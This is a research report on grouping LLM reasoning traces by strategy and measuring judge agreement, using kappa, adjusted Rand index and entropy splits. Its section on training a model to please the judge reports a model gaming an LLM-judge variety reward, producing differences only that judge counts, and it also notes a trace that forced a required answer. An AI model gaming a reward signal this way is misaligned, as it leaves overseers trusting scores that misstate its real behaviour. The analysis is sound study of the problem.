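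Extracting claims one trace at a time is probably safer than giving a model all the traces at once. The semantic step clustering paper put all 1,000 traces for one puzzle in Gemini 3 Pro's prompt for its prediction task. This cost about $280 and gave slightly worse predictions than using 20 traces. Judging by its responses, Gemini had resorted to keyword searches.

It is also hard to tell whether a trace's answer depends on the claims in the trace. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) studied models that write out the steps of a path-finding algorithm before giving a route through a maze. It found traces that broke none of the algorithm's rules but were followed by a route that contradicted the trace, which it calls trace–plan mismatches. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) asked models to play a seventh-grade student and reach a given wrong answer through a single plausible mistake. In one trace,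 Claude Sonnet 4 worked out the correct answer, 10, and then added a step to force the required answer, 4. A list of that trace's claims would include a correct derivation that its answer doesn't depend on.

### The bagel puzzle

One of the team's six test puzzles shows why denials matter. Someone puts a bagel flat on a table and slices it in half with a vertical cut, and the question is how many holes the two pieces have in total. The expected answer is 0, because the knife cuts through the ring on both sides of the hole and leaves two C-shaped pieces with no holes. The team used traces from Claude Sonnet 4.5 for this puzzle because it was too hard for gpt-oss-20b.

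There are at least two ways to reach 2 instead. A trace may use the horizontal cut people make for a sandwich, which gives two thinner rings with one hole each. Or it may use the right cut and get the right C-shaped pieces, but count the gap in each piece as a hole. The table shows ten invented traces.

| Traces | The cut is perpendicular to the table | The pieces are C-shaped | A C-shaped piece has a hole | Answer |
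|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | assert | assert | deny | 0 |
| 2 | deny | deny | omit | 2 |
| 2 | assert | assert | assert | 2 |

The traces in the batch don't all first diverge at the same commitment. Those in the second row read the question differently from the correct ones but reason correctly from that reading, since two rings do have two holes. The wording hardly supports their reading, because a vertical cut through a bagel lying flat can't be parallel to the table, but the difference is still one of interpretation, not counting. The traces in the last row read the question correctly and go wrong later, on what counts as a hole.

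A method that only checks for the claims of correct traces would miss this difference. The claim "a C-shaped piece has no hole" appears in all six correct traces and in none of the wrong ones, so checking for it would put both kinds of wrong trace in one group. The difference matters for fixing the errors. If the question said that the knife moves straight down at right angles to the table, the traces in the second row should mostly disappear, while those in the last row would probably remain.

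It is unclear how many of Claude's wrong answers came from each route. Both explanations appear in sample responses by Gemini 3 Pro, whose task was to predict how often a partial trace would end in each answer. The partial trace already described the cut as perpendicular to the table, and Gemini predicted that 82% or 84% of continuations would answer 0, depending on the prompt. It attributed most answers of 2 in general to the sandwich cut, and those it still expected here to the miscounted C-shape. These explanations are a model's conjectures, and at least one detail looks unreliable, since the response printed under the prompt without example traces cites "seed 1011" as one of the examples.

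### Results that correct traces share

Yan and colleagues built their dataset for reinforcement learning, where a trace that goes wrong only in the last step usually gets the same reward as one that is wrong throughout. They construct it in three stages:

1. They sample solutions from five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, aiming for five correct ones per problem. They drop problems with fewer than three.
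2. GPT-5.2 picks out the claims that appear consistently in the correct solutions, which Yan and colleagues call consensus nodes, and writes each one in several forms.
3. They remove nodes that merely restate the problem or a definition, and favour those with numbers or formulas.

The result is 5,577 mathematics problems with an average of 6.80 nodes each. The average ranges from 4.53 for GSM8K to 8.50 for the 2024 AIME. To score a new trace during training, the software standardises the notation for multiplication, fractions and variables, then computes node coverage, the share of the problem's nodes that the trace contains.

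Yan and colleagues describe this as replacing a vote on answers with a vote on intermediate nodes. The comparison is loose because GPT-5.2 decides which claims are consistent enough, and the method requires the right answer to choose the solutions. A wrong claim also can't become a node, however many traces share it. In the bagel puzzle, the claim that a C-shaped piece has a hole would never be a node, and the correct claim that it has no hole might not be one either, since it contains no formula.

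Matching by formula can also merge different claims. In the mapping solution to the cube problem, 1260 is first the number of line-ups and then the number of towers. In the trace that ends in 3780, it is the number of line-ups but not the number of towers. A rule that checks only for the number would find it in both traces.

Node coverage predicts only moderately well whether a solution is correct, as the AUROC values in the table show (guessing would score 0.5).

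| Model | Accuracy | Node coverage | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 80.1% | 0.769 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 93.3% | 67.9% | 0.741 |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.1% | 86.3% | 0.655 |
| DeepSeek-V4-pro | 95.0% | 73.6% | 0.630 |

DeepSeek-V4-pro, the only one of the four models not used to build the dataset, has the lowest AUROC. Yan and colleagues report areas under the precision–recall curve above 96% for every model, but a random score would already reach 92–95% because 92–95% of the answers are correct.

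A correct solution evidently doesn't have to state every node. DeepSeek's correct solutions had coverage 16.7 points higher than its wrong ones, which implies that the correct ones contained only about 74% of the nodes on average. Yan and colleagues take the differences in coverage as a sign that the models' reasoning could improve. A correct solution can also lack a node because it uses another method, leaves an easy step unwritten, or states the node in an unusual form that the matching rule misses. Terse writing may explain much of MiniMax-M2's low coverage, since the model wrote 61 tokens per node found, compared with 299 for Gemini.

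The pipeline captured 90.5% of the steps that human annotators had marked as key, but overall agreement was only 62.2%. Yan and colleagues attribute the gap to people listing fewer, broader steps. That fits the high recall, but it also means that many nodes are steps that the annotators did not consider key.

The training experiments show that a trace can contain the nodes without solving the problem. When Yan and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-4B-Base only for coverage, it reached 79.8% coverage on their test set, the highest in that series, but 65.0% accuracy. Rewarding only the final answer gave 77.4% coverage and 84.1% accuracy. Rewarding coverage first and answers later worked best and raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 58.4% to 66.6%. Coverage after that training was 76.7%, slightly lower than with the answer-only reward, so the gain probably didn't come from stating more of the nodes.

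### Decision pivots

A stronger claim comes from Cho, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Correct Reasoning Paths Visit Shared Decision Pivots*. They define decision pivots as minimal, checkable points that every correct line of reasoning has to visit, and they hypothesise that every incorrect one omits or contradicts at least one of them. Suppose also that visiting all the pivots guarantees a correct answer. If qₜ is the probability that the model gets pivot t right, then

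P(wrong answer) ≤ Σₜ (1 − qₜ)

With three pivots that the model gets right 95% of the time each, the error rate would be at most 15%. Both assumptions are doubtful, however. When Qwen3-4B-Base was rewarded for coverage, it stated more of the shared results but answered fewer questions correctly. In the cube-tower problem, the casework needs a count for each colour and the mapping needs the number of line-ups, so the only number that these correct solutions have to share is the answer. Commitments that appear in only some correct traces can therefore be more informative than shared ones, because they show which strategy a trace uses.

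To test whether pivots exist, Cho and colleagues had people label the pivots (key words or logical steps) for 500 questions. They then drew K samples per question and counted a success if at least one sample mentioned the pivot. Across seven models, success rates ranged from 85% to 96% with K = 10 and from 93% to 97% with K = 500.

We can infer little from these rates about how many traces visit a pivot. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, had a rate of 87% with ten samples. That could mean that every trace mentions the pivot for 87% of the questions, or that each trace mentions it with a probability of only 0.19, since at least one of ten would then do so with probability 1 − 0.81¹⁰ ≈ 0.88. The test also counts both correct and wrong traces. Supporting the hypothesis would require evidence that correct traces nearly always visit the pivots and that wrong ones miss or contradict at least one.

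Cho and colleagues also use the idea for training. They sample several correct solutions to a problem, have a fine-tuned copy of the model merge them into one short solution, and train the original model to prefer this over the solutions it came from. If there is no correct solution, they reveal the answer and ask for reasoning that leads to it. Training raised the accuracy of Qwen3-0.6B from 42.0% to 50.4% on LogiQA (logic questions), from 15.9% to 28.6% on MedQA (medical exam questions) and from 63.6% to 69.2% on MATH-500. The best competing method was 0.4 to 3.2 points behind. The merged solutions are evidently useful training data, but a short, clean solution might help even if it contained steps that other correct solutions don't need.

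### Answers from points along one trace

A list of claims doesn't show when a trace settles on its answer. Hammoud, Itani and Ghanem (2025), in *Beyond the Last Answer*, looked for this by making a model finish its reasoning from many points along a single trace:

1. The model writes one trace with greedy decoding.
2. The software cuts the trace at words that often mark a change of direction, such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm".
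3. From each cut, the model continues to a final answer, using either greedy decoding or sampling at temperature 1.0.
4. The most frequent of these answers replaces the original one.

In an example from the paper, the original trace ends in 50, but the most frequent intermediate answer is 96, which is correct. In a wrong bagel trace, continuations might vary between 0 and 2 if they start before the claim that each half still has its hole, and nearly all give 2 if they start after it. The claim at which the answers settle would be a good candidate for the commitment that decides the answer. The method gives only the claim's position, though, so someone still has to read the text there. With a single continuation per cut, a change from 0 to 2 may also be due to chance.

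In an example from *GCoT-Decoding* (2026), the right answer is "linebacker", but the original path gives a wrong answer that begins with "defensive". A branch that starts before the error, at the word "plays", reaches the right answer, while one that starts after the wrong phrase has begun doesn't. This is one hand-picked case with a short answer, and longer traces often correct earlier errors.

Hammoud and colleagues tested seven open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. Taking the most frequent answer instead of the original one raised accuracy by up to 13.33 points on the 2024 problems and 10 points on the 2025 problems, but lowered it in two cases, by 6.66 and 3.33 points. Each year's AIME has 30 problems, so the largest gain was four problems and the larger loss was two. They state that the original answer was never right when the most frequent one was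 wrong, but accuracy can only have fallen in those two cases if the original answer was right on some problems where the most frequent one was wrong.

Some of the gain may not come from the intermediate points. Hammoud and colleagues compare their vote with one greedy answer, and a vote over the same number of independent traces would probably also beat the greedy answer. They also capped every call at 8,192 new tokens. If the original trace hit the cap before it reached an answer, a continuation from a late cut had another 8,192 tokens to finish.

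The answers from different cuts had lower entropy, on average, for problems that the original trace solved than for problems it got wrong. But a trace that misreads the bagel question in its first sentence could give the same wrong answer, 2, from every cut.

### Near misses

*Stochastic CHAOS* uses intermediate results to sort the wrong traces. It labels a wrong trace a near miss if the trace follows the same high-level plan as at least one correct sample and agrees with it on most intermediate quantities. All other wrong traces are failures, including those with an early conceptual mistake, invented quantities or irrelevant reasoning. The formal condition for a near miss is

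overlap(τ, τ*) ≥ 0.7

where τ is the wrong trace, τ* is a correct one, and the overlap measures how far they agree on quantities and operations.

One problem in the paper makes a good test. Emma buys two packs of notebooks at $10 each, three single notebooks at $3 each, five pencils at $1 each and two erasers at $2 each, and gets 10% off. A correct trace adds 20 + 9 + 5 + 4 = 38 and subtracts 3.80 to get $34.20. A trace that has the same values until the subtraction but calculates 38 − 3.80 as 35.20 is clearly a near miss. The paper's labelled example is harder to follow, because the problem appears with a diagram captioned with ticket sales, while the text describes the branches in terms of apples.

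The label works less well on the two invented wrong traces for the cube towers. *Stochastic CHAOS* doesn't specify exactly how to compute the overlap, so overlap here means the share of the correct trace's intermediate results, excluding the final answer, that also appear in the wrong trace.

| Wrong trace | Closest correct trace | Overlap | Label | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgets the green case, answers 700 | Casework: 280, 420, 560 | 2/3 ≈ 0.67 | Failure | Slip |
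| Multiplies by three, answers 3780 | Mapping: 1260 line-ups | 1/1 = 1 | Near miss | Wrong premise |

The two labels should be swapped. The first trace omits one of only three intermediate results, which is enough to put it below the threshold. The second repeats the correct trace's only intermediate result and then relies on a false premise, which doesn't lower the score because it isn't a quantity. A separate check of the plan might catch the false premise. Counting operations as well as quantities would change the scores, and possibly the labels.

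Shared values are also weak evidence of a shared plan. In the tetrahedron problem, a wrong trace that used the determinant and then made a slip could still match the box solution on the volume, the surface area and the formula for the radius. A shared wrong answer is weak evidence too, because different misconceptions can lead to it. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* samples several traces for each wrong answer for this reason. Its prompt requires the model to follow one flawed method from the start and keep the arithmetic consistent. Such traces have no slips, yet some would count as near misses if they shared enough values with a correct solution.

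The label also depends on which other traces are in the batch. If all ten traces multiply by three, all ten are labeled failures because there is no correct sample to compare them with. Adding one correct mapping trace could turn them into near misses. *Stochastic CHAOS* offers little evidence on how well its labels work in practice. It describes the values in its main results table for reasoning as "simulated" in the caption, so figures such as the 15-point gain from sampling for DeepSeek-R1-Distill can't be treated as measurements.

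Recording which premises a trace contradicts would help with the cube-tower problem. The trace that answers 3780 contradicts a premise of the correct mapping trace, that each line-up gives exactly one tower. The trace that answers 700 contradicts no premise of the correct casework and only omits the last count. This suggests treating a contradicted premise as a sign of a rival argument, and an omission or a miscalculation from shared inputs as a sign of a slip.

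A threshold on the share of matching commitments would still be arbitrary. In the bagel table, the traces that miscount the C-shaped pieces agree with the correct ones on two of three commitments, or 0.67, so a threshold of 0.7, for example, would class them as failures. If the list also included the obvious claim that the bagel has one hole before the cut, they would agree on three of four, or 0.75, and the same threshold would class them as near misses.

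## How far the groupings can be trusted

Strategy groupings have no answer key, so researchers compare one grouping with another made by people or by a second judge. Two judges can make the same mistake, so high agreement doesn't prove that a grouping is right. If agreement is low, at least one grouping is wrong or the definition of a strategy is too vague.

### Measures of agreement

Raw agreement, the share of cases to which two coders give the same label, can be high by chance if one label is very common. Yang and colleagues' two AI coders agreed on whether a solution was valid in 93.9% of 924 cases. But two coders who each marked a random 90% of solutions as valid would agree on 82% of them (0.9² + 0.1²).

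Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement we would expect if each coder used the same mix of labels but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For validity it was 0.651, which implies a chance agreement of about 82%. The AI coders agreed less often on which strategy a solution used (85.4%), but kappa was higher, at 0.805, because chance agreement was only about 25% with many strategy labels to choose from.

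Kappa works when both judges use the same labels. If two judges form their own groups, group 1 for one judge may be group 3 for the other, so we instead compare whether they put each pair of traces together or apart. Suppose one judge sorts six traces into {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, and another moves trace 4 to get {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5, 6}. Of the 15 pairs, both judges put four together and keep six apart, so their raw pair agreement is 10/15 = 0.67. The other five pairs all involve trace 4.

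The adjusted Rand index corrects this figure for chance. Let T be the number of pairs that both judges put together, and let A and B be the numbers that each judge puts together. If the groups kept their sizes but the traces in them were random, the expected value of T would be E = AB/15 for the 15 pairs here. Then

ARI = (T − E) / ((A + B)/2 − E)

In the example, T = 4, A = 6, B = 7 and E = 2.8, so the index is (4 − 2.8)/(6.5 − 2.8) = 0.32. The table compares this with three other invented cases.

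| Group sizes, first judge | Change by the second judge | Raw pair agreement | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3 | Moves one trace | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| 50, 50 | Swaps four traces each way | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 50, 30, 20 | Merges the two smaller groups | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 16 | Splits off one trace | 0.88 | 0 |

The second and third rows have similar scores for different reasons. The judges in the second row recognise the same two strategies but disagree about eight traces. Those in the third row disagree only about how finely to divide the traces. Someone has to look at the groups to tell these two kinds of disagreement apart.

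The last row shows a weakness of the index. If one judge puts every trace in a single group and the other doesn't, the score is always 0, even if they differ on only one trace in 16. If both use a single group, the formula gives 0/0, which software usually counts as 1. Many problems have one dominant strategy, so a few borderline traces can greatly change the average score across problems.

### How well people agree

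Lee and colleagues asked 17 people with at least a bachelor's degree in an engineering-related field to judge whether pairs of solutions used the same approach. Two people independently judged each of 80 pairs, drawn from 20 problems. The two judges agreed on 64 pairs, or 80%. By the researchers' labels, half the pairs shared an approach, so chance agreement would be about 50% and kappa about 0.6.

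Agreement was 91% for intermediate algebra but only 67% for geometry and for counting and probability. On the same assumption about chance, these are kappas of roughly 0.8 and 0.3. Each figure is based on a few dozen pairs at most, but the gap is large. The cube-tower problem is a counting problem, so it is in one of the areas where people agreed least about what a strategy is.

The human coders in the study by Yang and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.865 on 30 problems, but this score measures whether two coders found the same strategies, not whether they would assign the same solution to the same strategy. Each coder listed the strategies in the posted solutions to a problem. Because the coders used different names, the team matched up their lists in a set of slots, then recorded which slots each coder had filled. The matching may have settled some disagreements before scoring began.

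The 93.3% raw agreement also counts slots that both coders left empty. Each problem had six slots, 180 in total, but the full set averages only 2.71 strategies per problem, so both coders probably left about half the slots empty. Without those slots, raw agreement would be roughly 86%. One pair of coders had a kappa of 0.786 and the other 0.934, but the pairs worked on different problems, so either the coders or the problems could explain the difference.

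### Judges compared with people

Lee and colleagues also used the 80 labelled pairs to test the judge, GPT-5.2. It matched the human label on 85% of them, which they describe as comparable to the 80% agreement between the two people. It differed from the label on only 2 of the 64 pairs where the two people had agreed, but on 10 of the 16 where they had not. Random guessing would differ on eight of those 16 on average. The researchers had settled the labels for those 16 pairs themselves, and the judge's answer may sometimes have been just as defensible.

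They repeated the test with Claude Sonnet 5, which also scored 85%, but with different errors.

| Judge | Clear pairs matched (of 64) | Disputed pairs matched (of 16) | Total (of 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 62 | 6 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57 | 11 | 68 |

Given these numbers, the two judges must have disagreed with each other on at least ten pairs, so they aren't interchangeable even though they agreed with people equally often.

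The 85% covers only correct solutions, which is a more serious gap for anyone studying disagreement. Lee and colleagues removed every solution with a wrong answer or faulty reasoning before the annotation. A judge could pass this test and still put a casework trace with a minor error in its own group, or merge the trace that answers 3780 with the correct mapping traces.

The human check also covered only pairs of solutions, whereas the full procedure sorts up to 64 solutions and merges whole groups. If the judge wrongly merges two groups of ten, that one decision creates 100 wrong pairs, compared with four for two groups of two. A high score on selected pairs therefore doesn't guarantee a low error rate in a full grouping.

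The way Yang and colleagues tested their AI coders probably inflated agreement with human reviewers. The reviewers saw a sample of solutions on which both AI coders had agreed, and for strategy labels the sample contained only valid solutions. Even in this easier set, the reviewers agreed with the AI label in just 84.7% of 261 cases (kappa 0.793), which means they would have changed about 40 labels.

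This affects the final data, because people adjudicated only the 184 solutions on which the AI coders disagreed. If the sample was typical, a human coder would dispute the labels on more than 100 of the remaining 740. Some of those disputes would be matters of opinion, but having people review only the AI coders' disagreements misses some doubtful labels.

Measured agreement on the validity labels depends heavily on which solutions are included. The two AI coders had a kappa of 0.651 over all 924 solutions. The kappa between people and the AI coders was 0.958, but this comparison included only solutions on which the two AI coders agreed, so it doesn't measure how reliable either coder is on an ordinary solution.

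The validity label also does a poor job of separating slips from bad arguments. Under the coding prompt, the AI coders must mark a strategy invalid if its final answer is wrong, although the prompt also contains a statement that valid reasoning can end in an arithmetic error. Under the stricter rule, the trace that leaves out the green cubes and the one that multiplies by three are both invalid, so two coders could agree perfectly on validity without being able to distinguish a slip from a bad argument.

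The choice of coders may also have biased the groupings. GPT-5.4 was both a coder and one of the four models under study, and the other coder, Gemini 3.1 Flash, came from the same family as Gemini 3.1 Pro. A model may match solutions in its own style more easily or accept them more readily. Using coders from developers whose models are not in the comparison would remove this doubt.

### Two judges, one set of summaries

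Yeo and colleagues compared two judges with each other instead of with people. They had 224 responses to each of 123 competition problems, 32 from each of seven versions of a model. GPT-6.1-Sol grouped summaries of these responses, and Claude Opus 5.5 then grouped the same summaries. The mean adjusted Rand index between the two groupings across problems was 0.72, about the same as in the second and third rows of the invented table.

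This is fairly good agreement, given that the judges could choose how finely to divide the summaries. But any mistakes in the summaries affected both judges. If the summaries of two different solutions left out what sets them apart, both judges would group them together and the index would count this as agreement. A second summariser would have to read the original traces to expose the error.

The index also doesn't show whether the study's conclusion depends on the judge. Yeo and colleagues' main coverage score mixes the number of strategies with the number of problems solved. To avoid this, they also took 27 problems on which every version could produce 32 correct responses and counted the strategies among those 32. Their method averaged 2.42 strategies per problem, the best competitor 2.10 and GRPO 1.74. These gaps are well below one strategy per problem, and a judge that more readily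 put responses in the same group might shrink them. Repeating the count with Claude's groups would test this more directly than the average index does.

Lee and colleagues repeated their counts with a second judge. The table shows strategy coverage in 16 correct solutions by Qwen2.5-3B before and after different kinds of training.

| Training | GPT-5.2 as judge | Claude Sonnet 5 as judge |
|---|---|---|
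| None | 2.30 | 2.13 |
| GRPO | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| Reward for distance between embeddings | 1.85 | 1.77 |
| Reward for varied wording | 1.52 | 1.76 |
| Reward for varied equations | 1.88 | 1.71 |

Every kind of training reduces coverage whether GPT-5.2 or Claude is the judge, but the ranking of the four methods depends on the judge. The reward for varied equations keeps the most coverage with GPT-5.2 and the least with Claude. The gap between GRPO and the reward for varied wording almost disappears with Claude. These results are good evidence of a general decline but not of a ranking, especially since retraining with a different random seed also changes coverage by about 0.1.

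### Training a model to please the judge

These checks all concern models that were not rewarded for producing what the judge would count as a new strategy, but training can add such a reward. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with a reward for variety, using Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a larger open-weight model, as the judge. The judge sorted the correct solutions to each training problem into groups, and each solution in a group of size n received a bonus based on 1/√n.

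With eight correct solutions in one group, the bonuses add up to 8/√8 = 2.83. Two groups of four give 4, and eight groups of one give 8. The model can get the same increase by finding new strategies or by writing one strategy in ways that make the judge split it.

During training, the coverage of the model trained for variety fell by 18%, from 2.03 to 1.66, as measured by the training judge. It fell by 38%, from 2.30 to 1.43, as measured by GPT-5.2, which took no part in the training. Some of this decline is the usual effect of reinforcement learning, since plain GRPO, with no reward for variety, lowered coverage by 16% on the training judge's scores and 22% on GPT-5.2's. On GPT-5.2's scores, the model trained for variety therefore used clearly fewer strategies than the plain GRPO model, but the training judge's scores show little difference between them.

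Two other versions of the bonus gave similar results. One used 1/n, and the other smoothed the 1/√n formula to allow for the small number of solutions per problem. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, coverage was about 1.5 for both, compared with 1.79 for plain GRPO. The training judge, however, rated both at least as varied as GRPO, with coverage of 1.71 and 1.79 against 1.70.

GPT-5.2 found more strategies than the training judge in the untrained model and after GRPO, but fewer in all three models trained on the training judge's reward. With the 1/√n bonus, this reversal happened within the first few training steps. The most likely explanation is that the model learned to produce differences that only the training judge counted as strategic. If one judge simply divided the traces more finely than the other, it should have found more strategies in every model.

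This did not show up in accuracy. On OlympiadBench, the three models got 29.4–29.7% of single samples right, compared with 27.8% for GRPO. Someone who monitored only accuracy and the training judge's count would have concluded that the reward was harmless and perhaps useful.

Lee and colleagues ran the experiment on only one small model. Their human check of GPT-5.2 used solutions from base models that had not been through this training, so they have no direct human evidence of how well GPT-5.2 sorts the trained model's solutions. Labelling a sample of those by hand would show whether the independent judge is right about the extra decline.

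The same risk applies to Hu and colleagues' training method, which also relies on a judge to reward rare strategies. They acknowledge that the judge may misgroup solutions when approaches overlap. Their hand count of human methods on 20 AIME problems is more independent evidence because it doesn't use the judge's groups. But the two versions of the model differed on only four problems, all in favour of the trained model. If training had no effect, this would happen one time in 16, so the result is encouraging but weak.

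### Safeguards

These weaknesses suggest several precautions, which are supported more by reasoning than by experiments measuring their effect. For studies of disagreement, the most important is to hide the final answers from the judge. Suppose a batch for the cube towers contains five casework traces that answer 1260, three casework traces that forget the last case and answer 700, and two mapping traces that answer 1260. Grouping these traces by strategy gives groups of 8 and 2. A judge that relies on the answers could instead produce groups of 7 and 3, mistaking the forgotten case for a different strategy.

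The adjusted Rand index between these two groupings is −0.13, slightly worse than chance. But if a second judge also sorted the traces by answer, the two judges would agree perfectly, so comparing judges can't reveal a clue that both of them use.

The studies differ in how much they reveal about the answers when traces are grouped. Hu and colleagues show the judge the full traces with their answers. Yang and colleagues include the answer but warn the coders not to match strategies by answer alone. Yeo and colleagues ask for summaries that describe only the strategy, leaving out arithmetic details and whether the answer is right. These summaries should hide most clues about the answer if the summariser follows the instructions.

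Deleting the last line of a trace isn't enough to hide its answer from the judge, because "280 + 420 = 700" also reveals it. But deleting every number would remove the multiplication by three, which is the decisive step in the trace whose answer is 3780. A summary could keep the operation and its justification while leaving out the result. We could test this by attaching different final answers to the same summaries and rerunning the judge. If the groups changed, the judge would be using the answers.

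If the traces arrive sorted by model or by answer, the judge may group neighbouring traces because of their position. Shuffling them protects against this. Order also matters when the judge works in chunks, because it determines which traces the judge compares directly. Yeo and colleagues shuffled the summaries with one fixed random seed, so the order is reproducible, but they tested only that order.

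It would be better to run the same judge on the traces in several orders and compute the adjusted Rand index between its own groupings. This would also help interpret disagreement with a second judge. A score of 0.72 between the two judges is about as good as we can expect if the first judge reaches only 0.75 with itself, but if it reaches 0.95, the two are probably applying different standards.

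The second judge should come from a different developer, and at least some of the traces should go through a second summariser. People can review the cases where the judges differ and a random sample of those where they agree, because in Yang and colleagues' study people disputed about 15% of the labels that judges agreed on. If the judge's groups feed into a training reward, the final evaluation needs a judge that the model wasn't trained against.

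Finally, we can test a judge on traces whose strategies we already know. Lee and colleagues wrote a prompt that makes a model follow a given plan step by step, but stop and report a mismatch if the plan doesn't work. They used it to find problems that can be solved in several ways, but the solutions could also serve as a test set. If we mix solutions written from two plans and remove the labels, a good judge should recover the two groups.

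The plans also need checking. On 50 human-labeled problems, Lee and colleagues' procedure for selecting problems with at least three distinct approaches had a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.87. Few of the problems it accepted were unsuitable, but it rejected about one in eight that people considered suitable. In a test set, leaving out a suitable problem does less harm than including one with a wrong label.

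We can also use known traces to test how the judge groups solutions with errors, which the human check left out because it covered only correct solutions. If we change 560 to 650 in a casework solution for the cube towers, so that its final answer becomes 1350, the judge should keep it with the other casework. If we replace the argument about the ninth place in a mapping solution with the claim that the leftover cube can have any colour, the judge should move it to a new group. A reworded copy of a correct solution should stay in the same group as the original.

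Such a test is easier than the real task if the solutions name their method in the first line, as a model following a plan might do. Removing these statements would make the test more realistic. The test problems should also be separate from those used to write the judge's prompt. Lee and colleagues developed the prompt on another, separately labelled set of problems and saved the 80 human-labelled pairs for the final check.

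## Tracing disagreement to rival methods or to slips

Once every trace has a strategy label, we can work out how much of the disagreement in the answers the labels account for. Let A be the final answer of a randomly chosen trace and S its strategy. A standard identity in information theory splits the entropy of the answers into two parts:

H(A) = I(A; S) + H(A | S)

H(A | S) measures disagreement within strategies. It is the average entropy of the answers within each strategy, weighted by the strategy's share of traces. The mutual information, I(A; S), is the rest of the answers' entropy and measures disagreement between strategies. With base-2 logarithms, an even split between two answers has an entropy of 1 bit.

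None of the studies described in this report computes this split for reasoning traces. Wu and colleagues come closest by computing the entropy of the answers within each strategy, but they use it only to decide which strategies to drop before a vote.

### Worked cases

The table shows three invented batches of 40 traces, with 20 traces per method. Each cell in the second and third columns gives the number of traces that reach answer X and the number that reach answer Y.

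| Batch | Method 1 | Method 2 | Total entropy (bits) | Within strategies | Between strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18, 2 | 2, 18 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| B | 10, 10 | 10, 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 20, 0 | 10, 10 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.31 |

Batches A and B both have 20 traces for each answer, so a vote or an entropy over answers can't distinguish them. In batch A, each method gives its less common answer 10% of the time, so the entropy within each method is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits. The method accounts for the other 0.53 bits of the 1-bit total. In batch B, knowing the method doesn't help predict the answer.

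Batch C could come from the cube-tower problem. All 20 mapping traces end in 1260, while half the casework traces omit the last case and end in 700. Strategy accounts for 0.31 of the 0.81 bits of disagreement even though every wrong answer is a slip, because casework is easier to get wrong than mapping. Between-strategy disagreement is therefore evidence of rival arguments only if the methods would still give different answers without slips.

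Coarse labels cause the opposite error. If a judge groups the traces that answer 3780 with the correct mapping traces, a conflict between rival arguments counts as disagreement within one strategy.

### Wrong labels and chance

Random labelling errors make strategy look less important than it is. Suppose a judge gives each trace in batch A the wrong label with probability 0.2. The share of traces labelled method 1 that answer X is then about 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. A 74–26 split has an entropy of 0.83 bits, so the part that strategy accounts for drops from 0.53 to about 0.17. Errors at this rate are plausible, since people disputed about 15% of the labels on which Yang and colleagues' AI coders agreed.

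Small clusters have the opposite effect. If 40 traces, 20 with each answer, are paired at random, a pair disagrees with probability 20/39 = 0.51, because 20 of the 39 possible partners for any trace have the other answer. The average entropy within pairs is then 0.51 bits, and the meaningless pair labels seem to account for the remaining 0.49 of the original 1 bit. If every trace had its own group, the labels would seem to account for the full bit. With two random groups of 20, they would seem to account for only about 0.02 bits on average.

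A shuffled-label test shows how much mutual information to expect by chance. We keep the groups fixed, shuffle the answers among the traces, recompute the mutual information and repeat this thousands of times. For batch A, only about one shuffle in two million would reach 0.53. Even a split as uneven as 15–5 and 5–15, roughly what remains after the labelling errors, would turn up in only one shuffle in 260. But if the traces were grouped into 20 pairs, 0.53 would be unremarkable, because the average shuffle would give 0.49.

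Shuffling can't detect a judge that used the answers to form the groups. The earlier batch had eight casework traces, three of which forgot the last case, and two correct mapping traces. The correct labels account for 0.12 of 0.88 bits, and more than half of all shuffles do at least as well, so the test would reject them. A judge that sorts by answer gets groups of 7 and 3, which account for all 0.88 bits. Only one shuffle in 120 matches that, so the test would accept these labels even though they are wrong.

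### From association to cause

Even a reliable association between method and answer doesn't show that the method caused the answer. A misreading early in a trace can lead to both an unusual method and an unusual answer. The answer can also affect the label. If the model gets a suspicious result, it may switch to a second method to check it. Labeling the trace by its final method then records the method used for checking rather than the one that first produced the result.

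*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example from traces in which the model Qwen3-8B decides whether to interview a job applicant. Traces containing the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" end in rejection 99% of the time, but the sentence has almost no effect on the decision because the earlier text has already determined it.

To find the cause of a disagreement, we have to change something and sample again. We can tell the model which strategy to use, or cut the traces where they diverge and sample new continuations.

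### Prescribing the strategy

To prescribe a strategy, we describe one method in the prompt and sample perhaps 20 traces, then repeat this for each other method. If the casework prompt usually gives 1260 and occasionally 700, the 700s are probably slips. If a prompt that treats the leftover colour as a free choice gives 3780 every time, the argument itself leads to the wrong answer. A judge still has to check that the traces follow the instructions, since a model told to use casework may switch to the mapping halfway through.

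Wu and colleagues use prescribed strategies to improve voting. They first tested how evenly models choose between strategies. GPT-4o-mini wrote 500 traces for each of several randomly chosen AIME problems, and OpenAI's o3 clustered the traces by strategy. For every problem, the most common strategy had more traces than all the others combined, and often more than twice as many. They call this imbalance strategy-selection bias.

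They also measured how far the mix of strategies was from uniform, using 100 traces per question on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. The divergence was 0.138 and 0.112 for GPT-4o-mini, and 0.089 and 0.074 for the stronger GPT-4.1-mini. If these are Kullback–Leibler divergences (the example they give) in natural logarithms, 0.138 corresponds to a split of about 76% to 24% between two strategies. With four strategies, the same value would mean a milder preference than the first experiment suggests. Wu and colleagues define strategies only for correct solutions, but most of GPT-4o-mini's traces were probably wrong, since its majority vote solved only 10% of the 2024 problems.

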